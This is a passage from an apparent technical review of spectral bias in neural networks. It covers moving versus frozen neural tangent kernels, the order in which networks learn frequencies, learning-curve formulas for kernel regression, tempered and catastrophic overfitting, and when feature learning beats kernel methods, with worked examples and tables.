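which ends at $K_0+\gamma\,yy^\top$. Now split the target into Fourier modes, and let $c_k$ be the amplitude of mode $k$ in the target and $r_k$ the amplitude of its remaining error. The formula implies that the kernel's strength at frequency $k$ has increased by $\gamma(c_k^2-r_k^2)$. A frequency the network has not begun to learn gains nothing, and one it has finished learning gains the full $\gamma c_k^2$. Adaptation of this kind strengthens the low frequencies first, because the initial kernel learns them first.

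Residual networks trained on 100 photographs behaved similarly to this simpler learner. When Shan and Bordelon rescaled the output so that the weights had to move further, the kernel aligned faster and more strongly, and the loss fell faster.

### A moving kernel on the circle

Kalvankar tracked individual frequencies in the ReLU network with one hidden layer on the unit circle. The target was a constant plus six waves with frequencies 1 to 6, whose amplitudes fell from 0.9 to 0.4. At each width, Kalvankar compared ordinary training with training under the frozen initial kernel.

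| Width | Kernel with the lower final loss | Change in the kernel during training |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | Moving, by a clear margin | Large |
| 256 | Moving, by a clear margin | Large |
| 512 | Moving, by a small margin | Much smaller |
| 1,024 | Frozen | Much smaller |

The result changes with width mainly because adding units improves the frozen kernel, while the loss under the moving kernel depends much less on width.

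At every width, the error still decayed first at low frequencies in early training. The kernel's strength rose most at the lowest frequencies. At width 128, it rose by a large factor for the constant and frequency 1 and by less for frequency 2, while the higher frequencies stayed weak. These increases were smaller in wider networks. The eigenfunctions did not become more like Fourier modes. Those for the constant and frequency 1 stayed close to their modes, but several at higher frequencies moved away early in training and only partly returned.

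Kalvankar concludes that training reinforces the low-frequency bias, and that this helps a narrow network more than the poorer match at high frequencies hurts it. The thesis presents this as a correlation. The explanation does not account for the smaller errors that the moving kernel also left at frequencies 3 and 4 at widths 128 and 256, because extra strength at frequencies 0 and 1 does not directly speed up learning at those higher frequencies. A small increase in strength at the higher frequencies may have been enough. The infinite-width eigenvalue at frequency 4 is only about 0.009, so adding another 0.009 would double the learning speed there but would look negligible next to the constant's eigenvalue of 0.55.

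The growth at the lowest frequencies could simply reflect the target, which had its largest amplitudes there. To test this, Kalvankar repeated the experiment with equal amplitudes and with amplitudes that rose with frequency. The average strength over the low-frequency block grew more in both cases than with the original target, and it grew most with equal amplitudes. But the average does not show which frequencies within the block gained, so the kernel may still have strengthened whichever waves were strong in the target.

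The size of the increase may depend on how hard the target is for the initial kernel. A natural measure of this difficulty is the sum $\sum_k c_k^2/\lambda_k$, which a fixed kernel keeps as small as the labels allow. With the infinite-width eigenvalues, the sum is about 105 for the original target, 317 for the target with rising amplitudes and 391 for the target with equal amplitudes. The measured increases rank the targets in the same order. Three targets are too few to establish a rule, but the sum plays a similar role in a theory of much longer training runs.

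Kalvankar suggests another reason for the growth at frequencies 0 and 1. Before the ReLU, each unit computes a wave of frequency 1 plus a constant, so the network contains these two frequencies directly and can strengthen them by changing the weights only a little. Training on a target that contains neither frequency would test this. If the kernel still gained most at frequencies 0 and 1, the cause would be the way the network receives its inputs.

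### When adaptation changes the power law

For a fixed kernel with eigenvalues $1/k^2$, the bandwidth grows as $\sqrt t$. In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) ask whether a kernel that changes during training can improve this exponent or only the constant in front of it. They analyse a model with two layers of trainable weights on top of the initial kernel's eigenfunctions. Training can reweight and combine these eigenfunctions but cannot add new ones.

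The answer depends on whether $\sum_k c_k^2/\lambda_k$ is finite for the target. If it is, feature learning lowers the loss by at most a constant factor, and the exponent stays the same. If the sum is infinite, the target is hard for the initial kernel and the exponent improves. With a fixed kernel the loss falls as $t^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ is now a number that measures how easy the target is. For hard targets, which have $\beta<1$, the moving kernel changes this to

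$$t^{-2\beta/(1+\beta)}.$$

The new exponent is almost twice the old one when $\beta$ is close to zero, and the advantage disappears at $\beta=1$.

For a ReLU network on the circle and a target whose amplitudes fall as $k^{-q}$, the difficulty is $\beta=q-\tfrac12$. The formulas of Bordelon and colleagues then give the following values:

| Target amplitudes | Exponent of the loss, fixed kernel | Exponent of the loss, moving kernel | Time to double the bandwidth, fixed kernel | Time to double the bandwidth, moving kernel |
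|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k^{-0.75}$ | 0.25 | 0.40 | 4 times as long | 2.4 times as long |
| $k^{-1}$ | 0.50 | 0.67 | 4 times as long | 2.8 times as long |
| $k^{-1.25}$ | 0.75 | 0.86 | 4 times as long | 3.4 times as long |
| $k^{-2}$ | 1.50 | 1.50 | 4 times as long | 4 times as long |

Functions with a jump typically have amplitudes that fall as $1/k$, so they are hard in this sense, while continuous functions with corners are easy because their amplitudes typically fall as $1/k^2$.

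The reason for the change is similar to that in the linear example, where the eigenvalue grew with the part of the target the network had already learned. In this model, the kernel grows as long as the learned part's contribution to $\sum_k c_k^2/\lambda_k$ grows. Both level off for an easy target but keep growing for a hard one. With amplitudes $1/k$, the kernel's size grows as $t^{1/3}$, so training 1,000 times as long makes it ten times larger.

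Their approximate formula for the remaining error in mode $k$ is $e^{-\lambda_k(t+\gamma t^{2-\chi})}$, where $\chi$ is the new exponent of the loss and $\gamma$ sets how fast the features move. The expression in parentheses is an effective training time shared by every mode, and in this approximation feature learning makes it grow at an increasing rate. The network therefore learns high frequencies sooner than it would with a fixed kernel, but it still learns the modes in the order of their initial eigenvalues.

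Bordelon and colleagues tested the exponents on ReLU networks of depth 4 and width 512, trained on fresh samples from the circle at every step. They varied both the target's amplitudes and the activation, and the loss closely followed the predicted power laws, including the unchanged exponent for easy targets. They also trained networks on digits and photographs, using enlarged versions of the image collections so that training never repeated an image. The loss on the digits matched the new exponent. On the photographs, the loss of a residual convolutional network followed it at first and later fell faster than predicted. Bordelon and colleagues suggest that the network may have developed features that are not combinations of its initial ones. These tests measured the total loss, so they support the predicted speed of learning more directly than the predicted order.

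### Stronger low frequencies and faster high ones

In the thesis, the moving kernel strengthened low frequencies. Much of the apparent conflict with these results comes from mixing absolute and relative changes. If the whole kernel doubles in size, the constant's eigenvalue rises from 0.55 to 1.1, and that of frequency 6 from 0.003 to 0.006. A plot of kernel strength then shows a large gain for the constant and almost none for frequency 6, even though the network learns both twice as fast.

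The settings also differ. Kalvankar's target has only seven components, so its sum $\sum_k c_k^2/\lambda_k$ is finite and the theory predicts no change in the exponent. Bordelon and colleagues use deeper networks, targets with components at arbitrarily high frequencies, and a weight scaling that keeps feature learning strong at any width. Under Kalvankar's scaling, feature learning weakens as the network gets wider.

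The thesis results do not fully agree with the theory. Growth in the thesis was not uniform, and the constant and frequency 1 grew by larger factors than frequency 2. At width 1,024, the moving kernel did worse than the frozen one at frequencies 3 to 6, whereas in the theory feature learning never slows training. The theoretical model leaves out the poorer match between eigenfunctions and Fourier modes that Kalvankar observed, which may explain the difference.

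### Weak patterns in larger models

Computing a full kernel matrix is too expensive for large models. Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, avoid it by measuring one number, the spectral position. It is the average eigenvalue of the patterns the model is currently learning, divided by the sum of all eigenvalues:

$$\chi_{\text{pos}}=\sum_k \gamma_k^2\,\frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_j\lambda_j},$$

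where $\gamma_k^2$ is the share of the current error signal that lies along eigenvector $k$. With $\lambda_k=1/k^2$, the position is 0.61 if all the error is in mode 1 and 0.006 if it is all in mode 10. The number can be calculated from the gradients of individual examples, at less than twice the normal cost of training.

Nikolaou and colleagues trained language models of several sizes on short stories, and models of the same design to predict the next pixel of a photograph. In both cases the spectral position fell by orders of magnitude during training. It fell furthest in the larger models and levelled off in the smaller ones. They call the ability to keep learning from small eigenvalues "spectral reach".

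The position would also fall with a fixed kernel, which learns the patterns with large eigenvalues first. The fall is therefore evidence that this order of learning persists in large models, but it does not by itself show that the kernel adapts. The sum of the eigenvalues is more informative. It stayed constant when only the last layer of a randomly initialised model was trained, but grew when all layers were trained. This growth offset roughly a factor of ten of the fall in position. The same happens in the model by Bordelon and colleagues, where the kernel grows while learning moves to weaker patterns.

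Another comparison used models with every layer frozen except the last. Models with pre-trained layers reached lower positions in the spectrum than those with random layers, at every size and on both datasets. Features from earlier training helped the last layer work on weaker patterns. Nikolaou and colleagues caution that they did not manipulate the spectrum directly, so the mechanism remains uncertain. A small eigenvalue in a language model also does not necessarily correspond to a high frequency, because the eigenvectors may not resemble waves.

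### Changing the optimiser

Preconditioned gradient descent changes the learning rates deliberately. Before each step it multiplies the gradient by a matrix that enlarges the step in directions where progress is slow. Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, study two classical versions. The Levenberg–Marquardt method replaces the rate $\lambda$ of each eigenvector with $\lambda/(\mu+\lambda)$, where $\mu$ is a damping constant. The Gauss–Newton method gives every eigenvector the same rate, except those with eigenvalues below a numerical cutoff, which it ignores. For $\lambda_k=1/k^2$ the rates are:

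| Method | Mode 1 | Mode 10 | Mode 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Levenberg–Marquardt, $\mu=0.01$ | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Gauss–Newton, no cutoff | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Jiang and colleagues fitted a small network with 80 hidden units to a sum of three sine waves at 100 points and tracked the error at the first ten frequencies. The errors decayed at very different rates under gradient descent, but at nearly the same exponential rate under Gauss–Newton. Levenberg–Marquardt came closer to a uniform rate as the damping decreased. The order in which a network learns frequencies therefore depends on the optimiser as well as the kernel, even in lazy training.

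The even decay ended at a clear point, which Jiang and colleagues identify as the move from lazy training to feature learning. They argue that the methods rely on a linear approximation of the network that no longer holds there. With infinitely small steps and no cutoff, however, Gauss–Newton shrinks every error at the same rate however the kernel changes, because it recomputes the correction at each moment. The finite steps or the ignored eigenvalues must therefore be responsible, since a changing kernel alone would not end the even decay. In several of their tests, the preconditioned methods also gave worse final accuracy on new data, and switching to a standard optimiser restored it.

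### Frequencies in the output

A network's results can also show spectral bias even when it learns all frequencies at the same rate. Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning*, trained networks to solve the Poisson equation by mapping the whole profile of force along a line to the whole profile of the resulting displacement. They trained with Adam and, at the end of training, computed the kernel that governs its updates, including Adam's separate step size for each weight.

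In fully connected networks, most of the remaining error lay in eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, as the decay formula suggests for a kernel that has stopped changing. But each eigenvector was spread over the output's sine modes as evenly as a random direction would be. Apart from the lowest frequencies, the error was therefore about the same at every frequency and fell at the same rate.

The relative error still rose steeply with frequency, because the true solution has smaller amplitudes at higher frequencies. If the absolute error is 0.001 at every frequency, the relative error is 0.1% for a mode with amplitude 1 and 100% for a mode with amplitude 0.001. A plot of relative error would therefore make it look as if the network had learned the low-frequency modes first.

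In a Fourier neural operator, by contrast, which has separate weights for each frequency, the kernel's eigenvectors stayed close to single sine modes, especially without nonlinear activations. When the training forces were smooth, the eigenvalues fell by about ten orders of magnitude across the band, and the network learned high frequencies more slowly than low ones, as usual. Much of this slowdown came from the training data. In a purely linear model, the rate at which the model learns each mode equals that mode's variance in the training forces. If mode $k$ has variance $1/k^4$, mode 10 takes 10,000 times as long to learn as mode 1, but if the variances are equal, all modes take the same time.

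The flat error of the fully connected networks is consistent with the results for coordinate networks, because "frequency" means something different in each case. In a coordinate network it describes how fast the output changes as the input moves, whereas in the Poisson problem it describes a pattern across the outputs for a single input. Shan and Bordelon note that the outputs of an infinitely wide network all have the same kernel and do not affect one another. A fixed kernel therefore has no preference for slow patterns across the outputs either. Ainslie and colleagues show that the decay formula still locates the remaining error late in training, as long as it uses the current kernel and its actual eigenvectors.

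### Rates, eigenfunctions and order

The fixed-kernel picture fails most clearly in its learning rates. Eigenvalues grew in nearly all the experiments with moving kernels, and for hard targets this growth changes even the exponent that relates training time to bandwidth. Predictions based on the initial kernel therefore often overestimate how long a network needs to learn a high frequency.

The eigenfunctions also change, though less uniformly. In Kopitkov and Indelman's image experiment, the leading eigenfunctions became more aligned with the target. In Kalvankar's experiments, the lowest eigenfunctions stayed close to Fourier modes, but several higher ones did not. When eigenfunctions depart from Fourier modes, the filter no longer acts on each frequency separately, as with the frozen kernels of narrow networks.

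The order from low to high frequencies is the most durable part, but no theorem guarantees it for a moving kernel. A small extension of the linear example shows how it could break down. Give each Fourier mode its own pair of weights, $f=\sum_k a_k w_k\sqrt{\lambda_k}\,\varphi_k$, and start with all weights small and each pair equal. The learned amplitude $p_k$ of a mode with target amplitude $c_k$ then follows

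$$\frac{dp_k}{dt}=2\sqrt{\lambda_k}\;p_k\,(c_k-p_k).$$

Apart from a logarithmic factor, the learning time is proportional to $1/(c_k\sqrt{\lambda_k})$. With $\lambda_k=1/k^2$ and equal amplitudes, mode 10 takes about 10 times as long to learn as mode 1, compared with 100 times for a fixed kernel. Here the learning time also depends on the amplitude, so the network would learn mode 10 first if mode 10's amplitude were 20 times that of mode 1.

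Rahaman and colleagues' experiment with rising amplitudes happens to test this case, because $c_k/k$ was the same for the slowest and the fastest wave. The small-weight model predicts similar learning times for the two, but the network learned the slow one first. Its kernel may have adapted, but not enough to cancel its initial bias toward slow waves.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*, suggest why the preference for smooth functions could survive as the kernel changes. A ReLU network's output bends only where one of its units switches on or off, so a rough change to the output requires rearranging many of these boundaries. Far more weight settings are compatible with smooth changes than with rough ones. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise in training, Zhang and colleagues derive that this noise drives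 the kernel towards giving smooth patterns the largest eigenvalues. The effect grows with the noise and vanishes without it. It probably cannot explain Kalvankar's result, because the loss there covers the whole circle and involves no random batches. Repeating that experiment with different amounts of label noise would show whether the effect exists and how strong it is.

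## When a fixed low-pass kernel generalises well

A network with a fixed kernel eventually fits any training labels, so a low training error is no evidence of accuracy on new inputs. That accuracy depends on the target, the number of samples, and the kernel's eigenvalues, which also set the speed of training.

### A formula for the test error

Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derived an approximate formula for the average error of kernel regression on new inputs. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, extended it to noisy labels, and Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, use an equivalent, more compact version. Let the target be $\sum_i c_i\varphi_i$, where $\varphi_i$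 are the kernel's eigenfunctions, and let every label contain independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If the network trains to zero error on $n$ random samples, its expected squared error on a new noisy label is approximately

$$E \approx \frac{n}{n-\sum_j L_j^2}\Big[\sum_i (1-L_i)^2c_i^2+\sigma^2\Big],\qquad L_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa},\qquad \sum_i L_i=n.$$

The learnability $L_i$ is the share of component $i$ that the network recovers on average. It is close to 1 if the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is far above the threshold $\kappa$, and close to 0 if it is far below. The last equation determines $\kappa$ by requiring the learnabilities to add up to the number of samples. More samples therefore lower the threshold, which lets the network learn eigenfunctions with progressively smaller eigenvalues. The fraction in front is always greater than 1. It accounts for how a random sample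 mixes the eigenfunctions, so that noise and unlearned parts of the target also corrupt the learned parts.

Bordelon and colleagues derived the formula both by adding samples one at a time, treating $n$ as continuous, and by using the replica method from statistical physics. Neither derivation is a rigorous proof, but they give the same result.

### Two targets on the circle

Take the circle again, with $\lambda_k=1/k^2$ for the sine and the cosine at each frequency $k$, and give the constant a very large eigenvalue so that one sample is enough to learn it. The equation for $\kappa$ then has a simple solution,

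$$L_k=\frac{1}{1+(\pi k/n)^2},$$

and the fraction in front equals 2. Learnability drops to one half at frequency $n/\pi$, somewhat below the Nyquist frequency $n/2$ of evenly spaced samples. With 20 samples it is 0.91 at frequency 2 and 0.22 at frequency 12.

Two noise-free targets each have a total power of 1, where power means squared amplitude. One has 90% of its power at frequency 2 and 10% at frequency 12, and the other has these percentages reversed.

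| | Mostly low-frequency target | Mostly high-frequency target |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, 20 samples | 0.14 | 1.10 |
| Exact average, 20 samples | 0.18 | 1.15 |
| Formula, 80 samples | 0.007 | 0.06 |
| Exact average, 80 samples | 0.02 | 0.21 |

With 20 samples, the network learns most of the first target. On the second, it fits all 20 labels perfectly but does worse than always predicting zero, which would give an error of 1.

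The error can be calculated exactly because this kernel joins neighbouring samples with straight lines, so one can average over all random positions of the points. The formula ranks the targets correctly but underestimates the error, increasingly so with more samples. For a slow wave and a very large sample, it predicts one eighth of the exact error. It treats the eigenfunctions' values as independent Gaussian random numbers, which misses the effect of the occasional wide gap between random points on a line.

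The formula did much better in experiments with more input dimensions. Bordelon and colleagues trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 10,000 units on 30-dimensional inputs from a sphere, using targets made of spherical harmonics of a single degree. The test errors closely followed the formula. The errors of a network with 500 units in each hidden layer also followed it closely. That network began to learn degree-2 targets only after about 200 samples and made no progress on degree-4 targets with any sample size they tried.

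### Task–model match

Canatar and colleagues summarise how well a target suits a kernel by the share of its power in the $m$ leading eigenfunctions,

$$C(m)=\frac{\sum_{i\le m}c_i^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}.$$

They call this task-model alignment, but the name "task–model match" avoids confusion with kernel alignment. If one noise-free target has a higher $C(m)$ than another at every $m$, the formula gives it a lower ratio of error to total power at every sample size.

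The test used handwritten digits and the NTK of a network with one hidden layer. Telling zeros from ones took fewer examples than telling eights from nines. The kernel's eigenvalues were nearly the same on the two pairs of digits, so the spectrum alone could not explain the difference. The cumulative power $C(m)$ rose faster for zeros and ones. The formula reproduced both error curves.

We can use the match to compare targets for one kernel, but to compare kernels we also need their eigenvalues. All low-pass kernels on the circle have the same eigenfunctions in the same order, so a given target has the same $C(m)$ under each of them. The kernels' errors can still differ greatly, as the checkerboard tests of $\omega$ showed for images.

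### Why extra weights need not cause overfitting

A network with far more weights than samples can fit the labels in infinitely many ways, and most of them are useless between the samples. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Linear Frequency Principle Model to Understand the Absence of Overfitting*, explain why training tends to avoid those fits. Their model has one equation for each frequency $\xi$:

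$$\frac{\partial \hat u(\xi,t)}{\partial t}=-\gamma(\xi)\,\hat u_\rho(\xi,t).$$

Here $\hat u$ is the Fourier transform of the network's error over all inputs, and $\hat u_\rho$ is the transform of the error at the training inputs alone. The rate $\gamma$ falls with frequency. Luo, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *On the exact computation of linear frequency principle dynamics and its generalization*, derive the equation from the NTK of a very wide network with one hidden layer and widely spread initial biases. For ReLU and $d$ input dimensions,

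$$\gamma(\xi)=\frac{A}{|\xi|^{d+1}}+\frac{B}{|\xi|^{d+3}},$$

where $A$ and $B$ depend on the initial weights.

If the output starts at zero, training selects the function $h$ that fits the labels with the smallest value of

$$\mathcal E(h)=\int\frac{|\hat h(\xi)|^2}{\gamma(\xi)}\,d\xi.$$

This is the continuous form of the sum $\sum_k c_k^2/\lambda_k$ that any fixed kernel minimises. In one dimension, minimising the $A$ term alone joins the samples with straight lines, and minimising the $B$ term alone gives a smooth cubic spline. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with 40,000 hidden units from two initial weight scales, and the outputs nearly matched the predicted curves. With two or more input dimensions, the model leaves out a term for changes in the direction of the input weights. Its predictions were still accurate for a network with 160,000 hidden units that they trained on four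 points in the plane, so the missing term seems to have mattered little there.

The true target $f$ also fits the labels, so the function that training selects cannot have a larger $\mathcal E$ than $f$. Zhang and colleagues use this to prove that, with high probability, the test error is at most a constant times $\mathcal E(f)/\sqrt n$. The number of weights does not appear in the bound. A larger network can represent more bad fits, but training still selects the fit with the least high-frequency content.

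The same bound is large for a target with a lot of power at high frequencies, so the model also predicts that networks should fail on such targets. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the parity function, the product of ten inputs that are each $+1$ or $-1$. A network with 100% accuracy on the training examples scored 38% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. A score below chance is plausible because changing any one input reverses the correct answer. All ten nearest neighbours of a new example therefore have the opposite label, and a fit that varies slowly will tend to give the new example their label. By contrast, a small convolutional network reached 68% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%.

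The photographs are weaker evidence than the parity function, because Zhang and colleagues measured their frequencies only along the direction in which the images vary most. A target can vary slowly in that direction and quickly in others. The bound is also very loose for some easy problems. A function with a single jump has infinite $\mathcal E$ even in one dimension, so the bound gives no guarantee. The learning-curve theory predicts that the error on such a function falls as $1/n$, the same rate as joining random samples with straight lines.

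### Noise and early stopping

Noise usually contains all frequencies equally, so it has about the same power along every eigenvector of the kernel matrix. Early in training the network has fitted only the components along the leading eigenvectors, which contain a small part of the noise. With $\lambda_k=1/k^2$ and 1,000 evenly spaced samples, the network has learned 98% of the amplitude of mode 5 by $t=100$ but only about 2% of the noise's power. By $t=1{,}600$ it has learned about 8% of the noise's power. Stopping early therefore works well when the target lies mainly in the leading eigenfunctions, although it does not remove noise at the target's own frequencies.

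A ridge penalty has a similar effect. It adds a constant $\delta$ to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, so kernel regression no longer fits the labels exactly. The fit keeps a share $n\lambda/(n\lambda+\delta)$ of the label component with eigenvalue $\lambda$, whereas early stopping at time $t$ keeps $1-e^{-\lambda t}$. For small eigenvalues, the two shares are approximately equal when $t=n/\delta$.

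If training continues to zero error, the network fits all the noise at the training points. How much this harms predictions elsewhere depends on how fast the eigenvalues fall. Mallinar and colleagues put eigenvalues $\lambda_i=i^{-\alpha}$ into the formula, where $i$ counts individual eigenfunctions, and found that the expected error on a new noisy label approaches $\alpha\sigma^2$ as the sample grows. A perfect predictor would have an error of $\sigma^2$, so fitting the noise adds $(\alpha-1)\sigma^2$.

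| Kernel | Eigenvalues | Error added by fitting noise, large $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU NTK, data on a circle | $i^{-2}$ | $\sigma^2$ |
| ReLU NTK, data on a 10-dimensional sphere | $i^{-1.1}$ | $0.1\,\sigma^2$ |
| Gaussian kernel | faster than any power | grows without limit |

Mallinar and colleagues call the overfitting tempered in the first two cases and catastrophic in the last. We can also check the formula on the circle, where a straight line between two noisy samples adds an average error of $\tfrac23\sigma^2$. The predicted $\sigma^2$ is 1.5 times this value, but it has the right order of magnitude.

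A stronger preference for smooth functions makes noise more harmful. A kernel with slowly falling eigenvalues has many weak high-frequency patterns, which can combine to form a narrow spike at each noisy label and leave the prediction nearly unchanged a short distance away. If the eigenvalues fall quickly, smoother patterns have to fit the noise, and this causes large swings in the prediction between samples.

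*An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) makes this exact using the effective rank $r_k$, which is the sum of all eigenvalues after the first $k$ divided by the largest of them. This is roughly the number of weak patterns available. As the sample grows, overfitting becomes harmless if $k/r_k$ tends to zero, tempered if it tends to a positive number, and catastrophic if it tends to infinity. For $\lambda_i=i^{-\alpha}$, the ratio tends to $\alpha-1$, which equals the amount of added noise in the formula. For $\lambda_i=e^{-i}$, the effective rank never exceeds $e$, so the ratio grows without limit.

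In a sinusoidal network with a fixed, roughly Gaussian kernel, the catastrophic case should be hard to reach. The tiny eigenvalues that would cause it also make fitting the noise unrealistically slow, so training nearly always amounts to early stopping.

A spectrum with a sharp edge has a different problem. Canatar and colleagues analyse a kernel with $N$ equal eigenvalues and no others, which resembles the box-shaped spectrum of a SIREN with one hidden layer. For a target with total power 1 inside the band, the error relative to the clean target is

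$$1-\frac nN+\frac{\sigma^2n}{N-n}\quad\text{for } n<N,\qquad\qquad \frac{\sigma^2N}{n-N}\quad\text{for } n>N.$$

With $N=100$ and $\sigma^2=0.1$, the error is 0.6 for 50 samples, 1.0 for 90 and 9.9 for 99, then falls to 0.1 for 200. More data can make predictions much worse when the number of samples is close to the number of patterns in the band. A suitable ridge penalty removes the peak. Evenly spaced samples also avoid it, because the waves in the band stay orthogonal when sampled at those points.

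Mallinar and colleagues looked for these effects in trained networks, which do not meet the conditions of the theory. They trained a ReLU network with 500 units per layer to predict the constant 1 from labels with noise of variance 1. Its test error soon came close to the best possible value, but rose once the training error dropped below the noise level, then levelled off. They also trained large residual networks to zero training error on photographs with some of the labels flipped. The test error settled well above zero, even as the training set grew. On street-view images of the digits 0 and 1, also with flipped labels, networks approached zero test error with more data when training was stopped at the best moment. These results resemble tempered overfitting, but they do not show that the spectrum of a fixed kernel is the cause.

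### Smooth functions of many inputs

A network's bias towards smooth functions helps it generalise only when the target is also smooth, which the parity function is not. With many input dimensions, even a smooth target is not enough, because there are too many possible smooth functions.

For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, Bordelon and colleagues show that the kernel learns the patterns of degree $k$ only when there are about as many samples as such patterns, which Yang and Salman count as $d^k/k!$. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, so there are 3,072 patterns of degree 1 and about 4.7 million of degree 2. If photographs filled their input space evenly, the 50,000 training images would be enough to learn linear functions and little else. The kernel could not learn the product of two pixel values from this dataset, even though that function is very smooth.

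The linear frequency-principle bound has the same problem. Because $\gamma$ falls as $1/|\xi|^{d+1}$, $\mathcal E(f)$ is finite only if the target has about $(d+1)/2$ well-behaved derivatives. For CIFAR-10 images, that means more than 1,500 derivatives, and there is no obvious reason for an image-classification function to be that smooth.

Kernels do better than this on real images because the images vary far more in some directions than in others. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, propose an explicit formula for the eigenvalues in this case. Let $\gamma_i$ now be the variance of the data along its $i$-th principal direction. A polynomial with degree $\alpha_i$ in each direction $i$ has the approximate eigenvalue

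$$\lambda_\alpha\approx c_{|\alpha|}\prod_i\gamma_i^{\alpha_i},$$

where $|\alpha|$ is the total degree and the constant $c_{|\alpha|}$ comes from the kernel. The eigenfunctions are Hermite polynomials, the natural set of perpendicular polynomials for Gaussian data.

Suppose all the constants equal 1, and the variance is 0.1 in the leading direction and 0.001 in a minor one. A quadratic function of the leading direction then has eigenvalue 0.01, and a linear function of the minor direction has eigenvalue 0.001. The kernel learns the quadratic function from fewer samples, even though it is curved. "Smooth" in the slogan must therefore mean smooth relative to the spread of the data. A target that depends on a detail that varies little across the images can be hard to learn, even if the dependence is simple.

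Karkada and colleagues tested the formula on ImageNet, street-view house numbers and CIFAR-5m, a much larger relative of CIFAR-10, and the predicted eigenvalues and eigenfunctions agreed well with the computed ones. They also predicted the test error at each sample size from the covariance of the images and a polynomial expansion of the target, without computing a kernel matrix. The formula was less accurate on simpler data, such as handwritten digits and tables of measurements, whose distributions are less Gaussian. It also requires the constants $c_{|\alpha|}$ to fall fast enough with degree and, for the ReLU NTK, data that vary in many directions.

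They also trained ReLU networks in the feature-learning regime on single Hermite polynomials. The predicted eigenvalues still gave the right order of learning, but training time was proportional to $1/\sqrt\lambda$ instead of $1/\lambda$, as in the small-weight model with one pair of weights per mode. The predicted order can thus remain correct when the kernel changes during training, but the number of samples a fixed kernel needs may be a poor estimate of the number the network needs. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) found that regression with the NTK performed about as well as a trained network on CIFAR-10 up to about 10,000 images, but much worse on some artificial targets.

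## Whether moving the weights improves generalisation

The most direct test of feature learning compares a trained network with regression that uses the network's initial kernel. The two methods become identical if the weights barely move, so a lasting difference in test error shows the effect of moving them. The trained network often has lower test error, but kernel regression does better on some ordinary image data.

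### One relevant coordinate among a thousand

Suppose each input is a list of 1,000 independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, and the target is $x_1^2-1$, which depends only on the first number. The NTK of a fully connected network treats all directions in input space alike, so it has essentially the same eigenvalue for all 500,500 quadratic patterns, including this target. These patterns are the 1,000 of the form $x_i^2-1$ and the 499,500 products $x_ix_j$ with $i \neq j$.

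In the learning-curve formula for a fixed kernel, the learnabilities of all patterns add up to the number of samples. With 50,000 samples, each quadratic pattern can have a learnability of at most 0.1, so at least 81% of the target's power is left unlearned. The kernel needs around half a million samples to learn a function of one variable.

A network with movable weights could turn its hidden units towards the first coordinate and then fit a one-dimensional curve. It would have to find one direction, which takes 1,000 numbers to specify. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) cites results for a similar case, in which the target is the output of a single hidden unit. A network with one unit learns this target from about $d\log d$ samples, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates, or about 7,000 samples for $d=1{,}000$, ignoring constant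 factors. The kernel's error stays above a fixed level even if the number of samples grows as any fixed power of $d$.

### When the data vary along the relevant directions

This disadvantage shrinks if the relevant coordinate has a larger variance than the others, say $r^2$ instead of 1. The quadratic part of the kernel is proportional to $(x\cdot x')^2$, so the eigenvalue of $x_1^2-1$, suitably rescaled, grows as $r^4$. The eigenvalues of all the other quadratic patterns still add up to about $d^2$ in the same units, so the kernel can learn the target with about $d^2/r^4$ samples.

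Ghorbani and colleagues prove a general version. If the target depends on $d_0$ directions, each with $r^2$ times the variance of the rest, the kernel learns the target's degree-$\ell$ part from about

$$n\approx d_{\text{eff}}^{\,\ell},\qquad d_{\text{eff}}=\max\!\big(d_0,\;d/r^2\big)$$

samples. For the quadratic target with 1,000 inputs, the rule gives the following rough values:

| Variance of the relevant coordinate | Effective dimension | Samples the kernel needs |
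|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 |

The rule ignores constant factors, so the first row is twice the exact count of patterns. The theorem also assumes that $d_0$ grows with $d$, so applying it to a single coordinate is informal. Once $r^2$ exceeds $d/d_0$, the kernel does about as well as if it received only the relevant coordinates.

For networks, Ghorbani and colleagues prove that how well a network of a given width can represent the target does not depend on $r$, but they do not prove that gradient descent finds this representation. They tested trained networks in simulations with 1,024-dimensional inputs and a degree-4 target that depended on 16 directions. The formula implies that the kernel needs about a trillion samples if all directions vary equally, and about 65,000 if the relevant directions have at least 64 times the variance of the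 others. A network with 4,096 hidden units had a much lower test error than the kernel. Its error rose as the relevant directions became less prominent, though more slowly than the kernel's, and the theory does not explain this rise.

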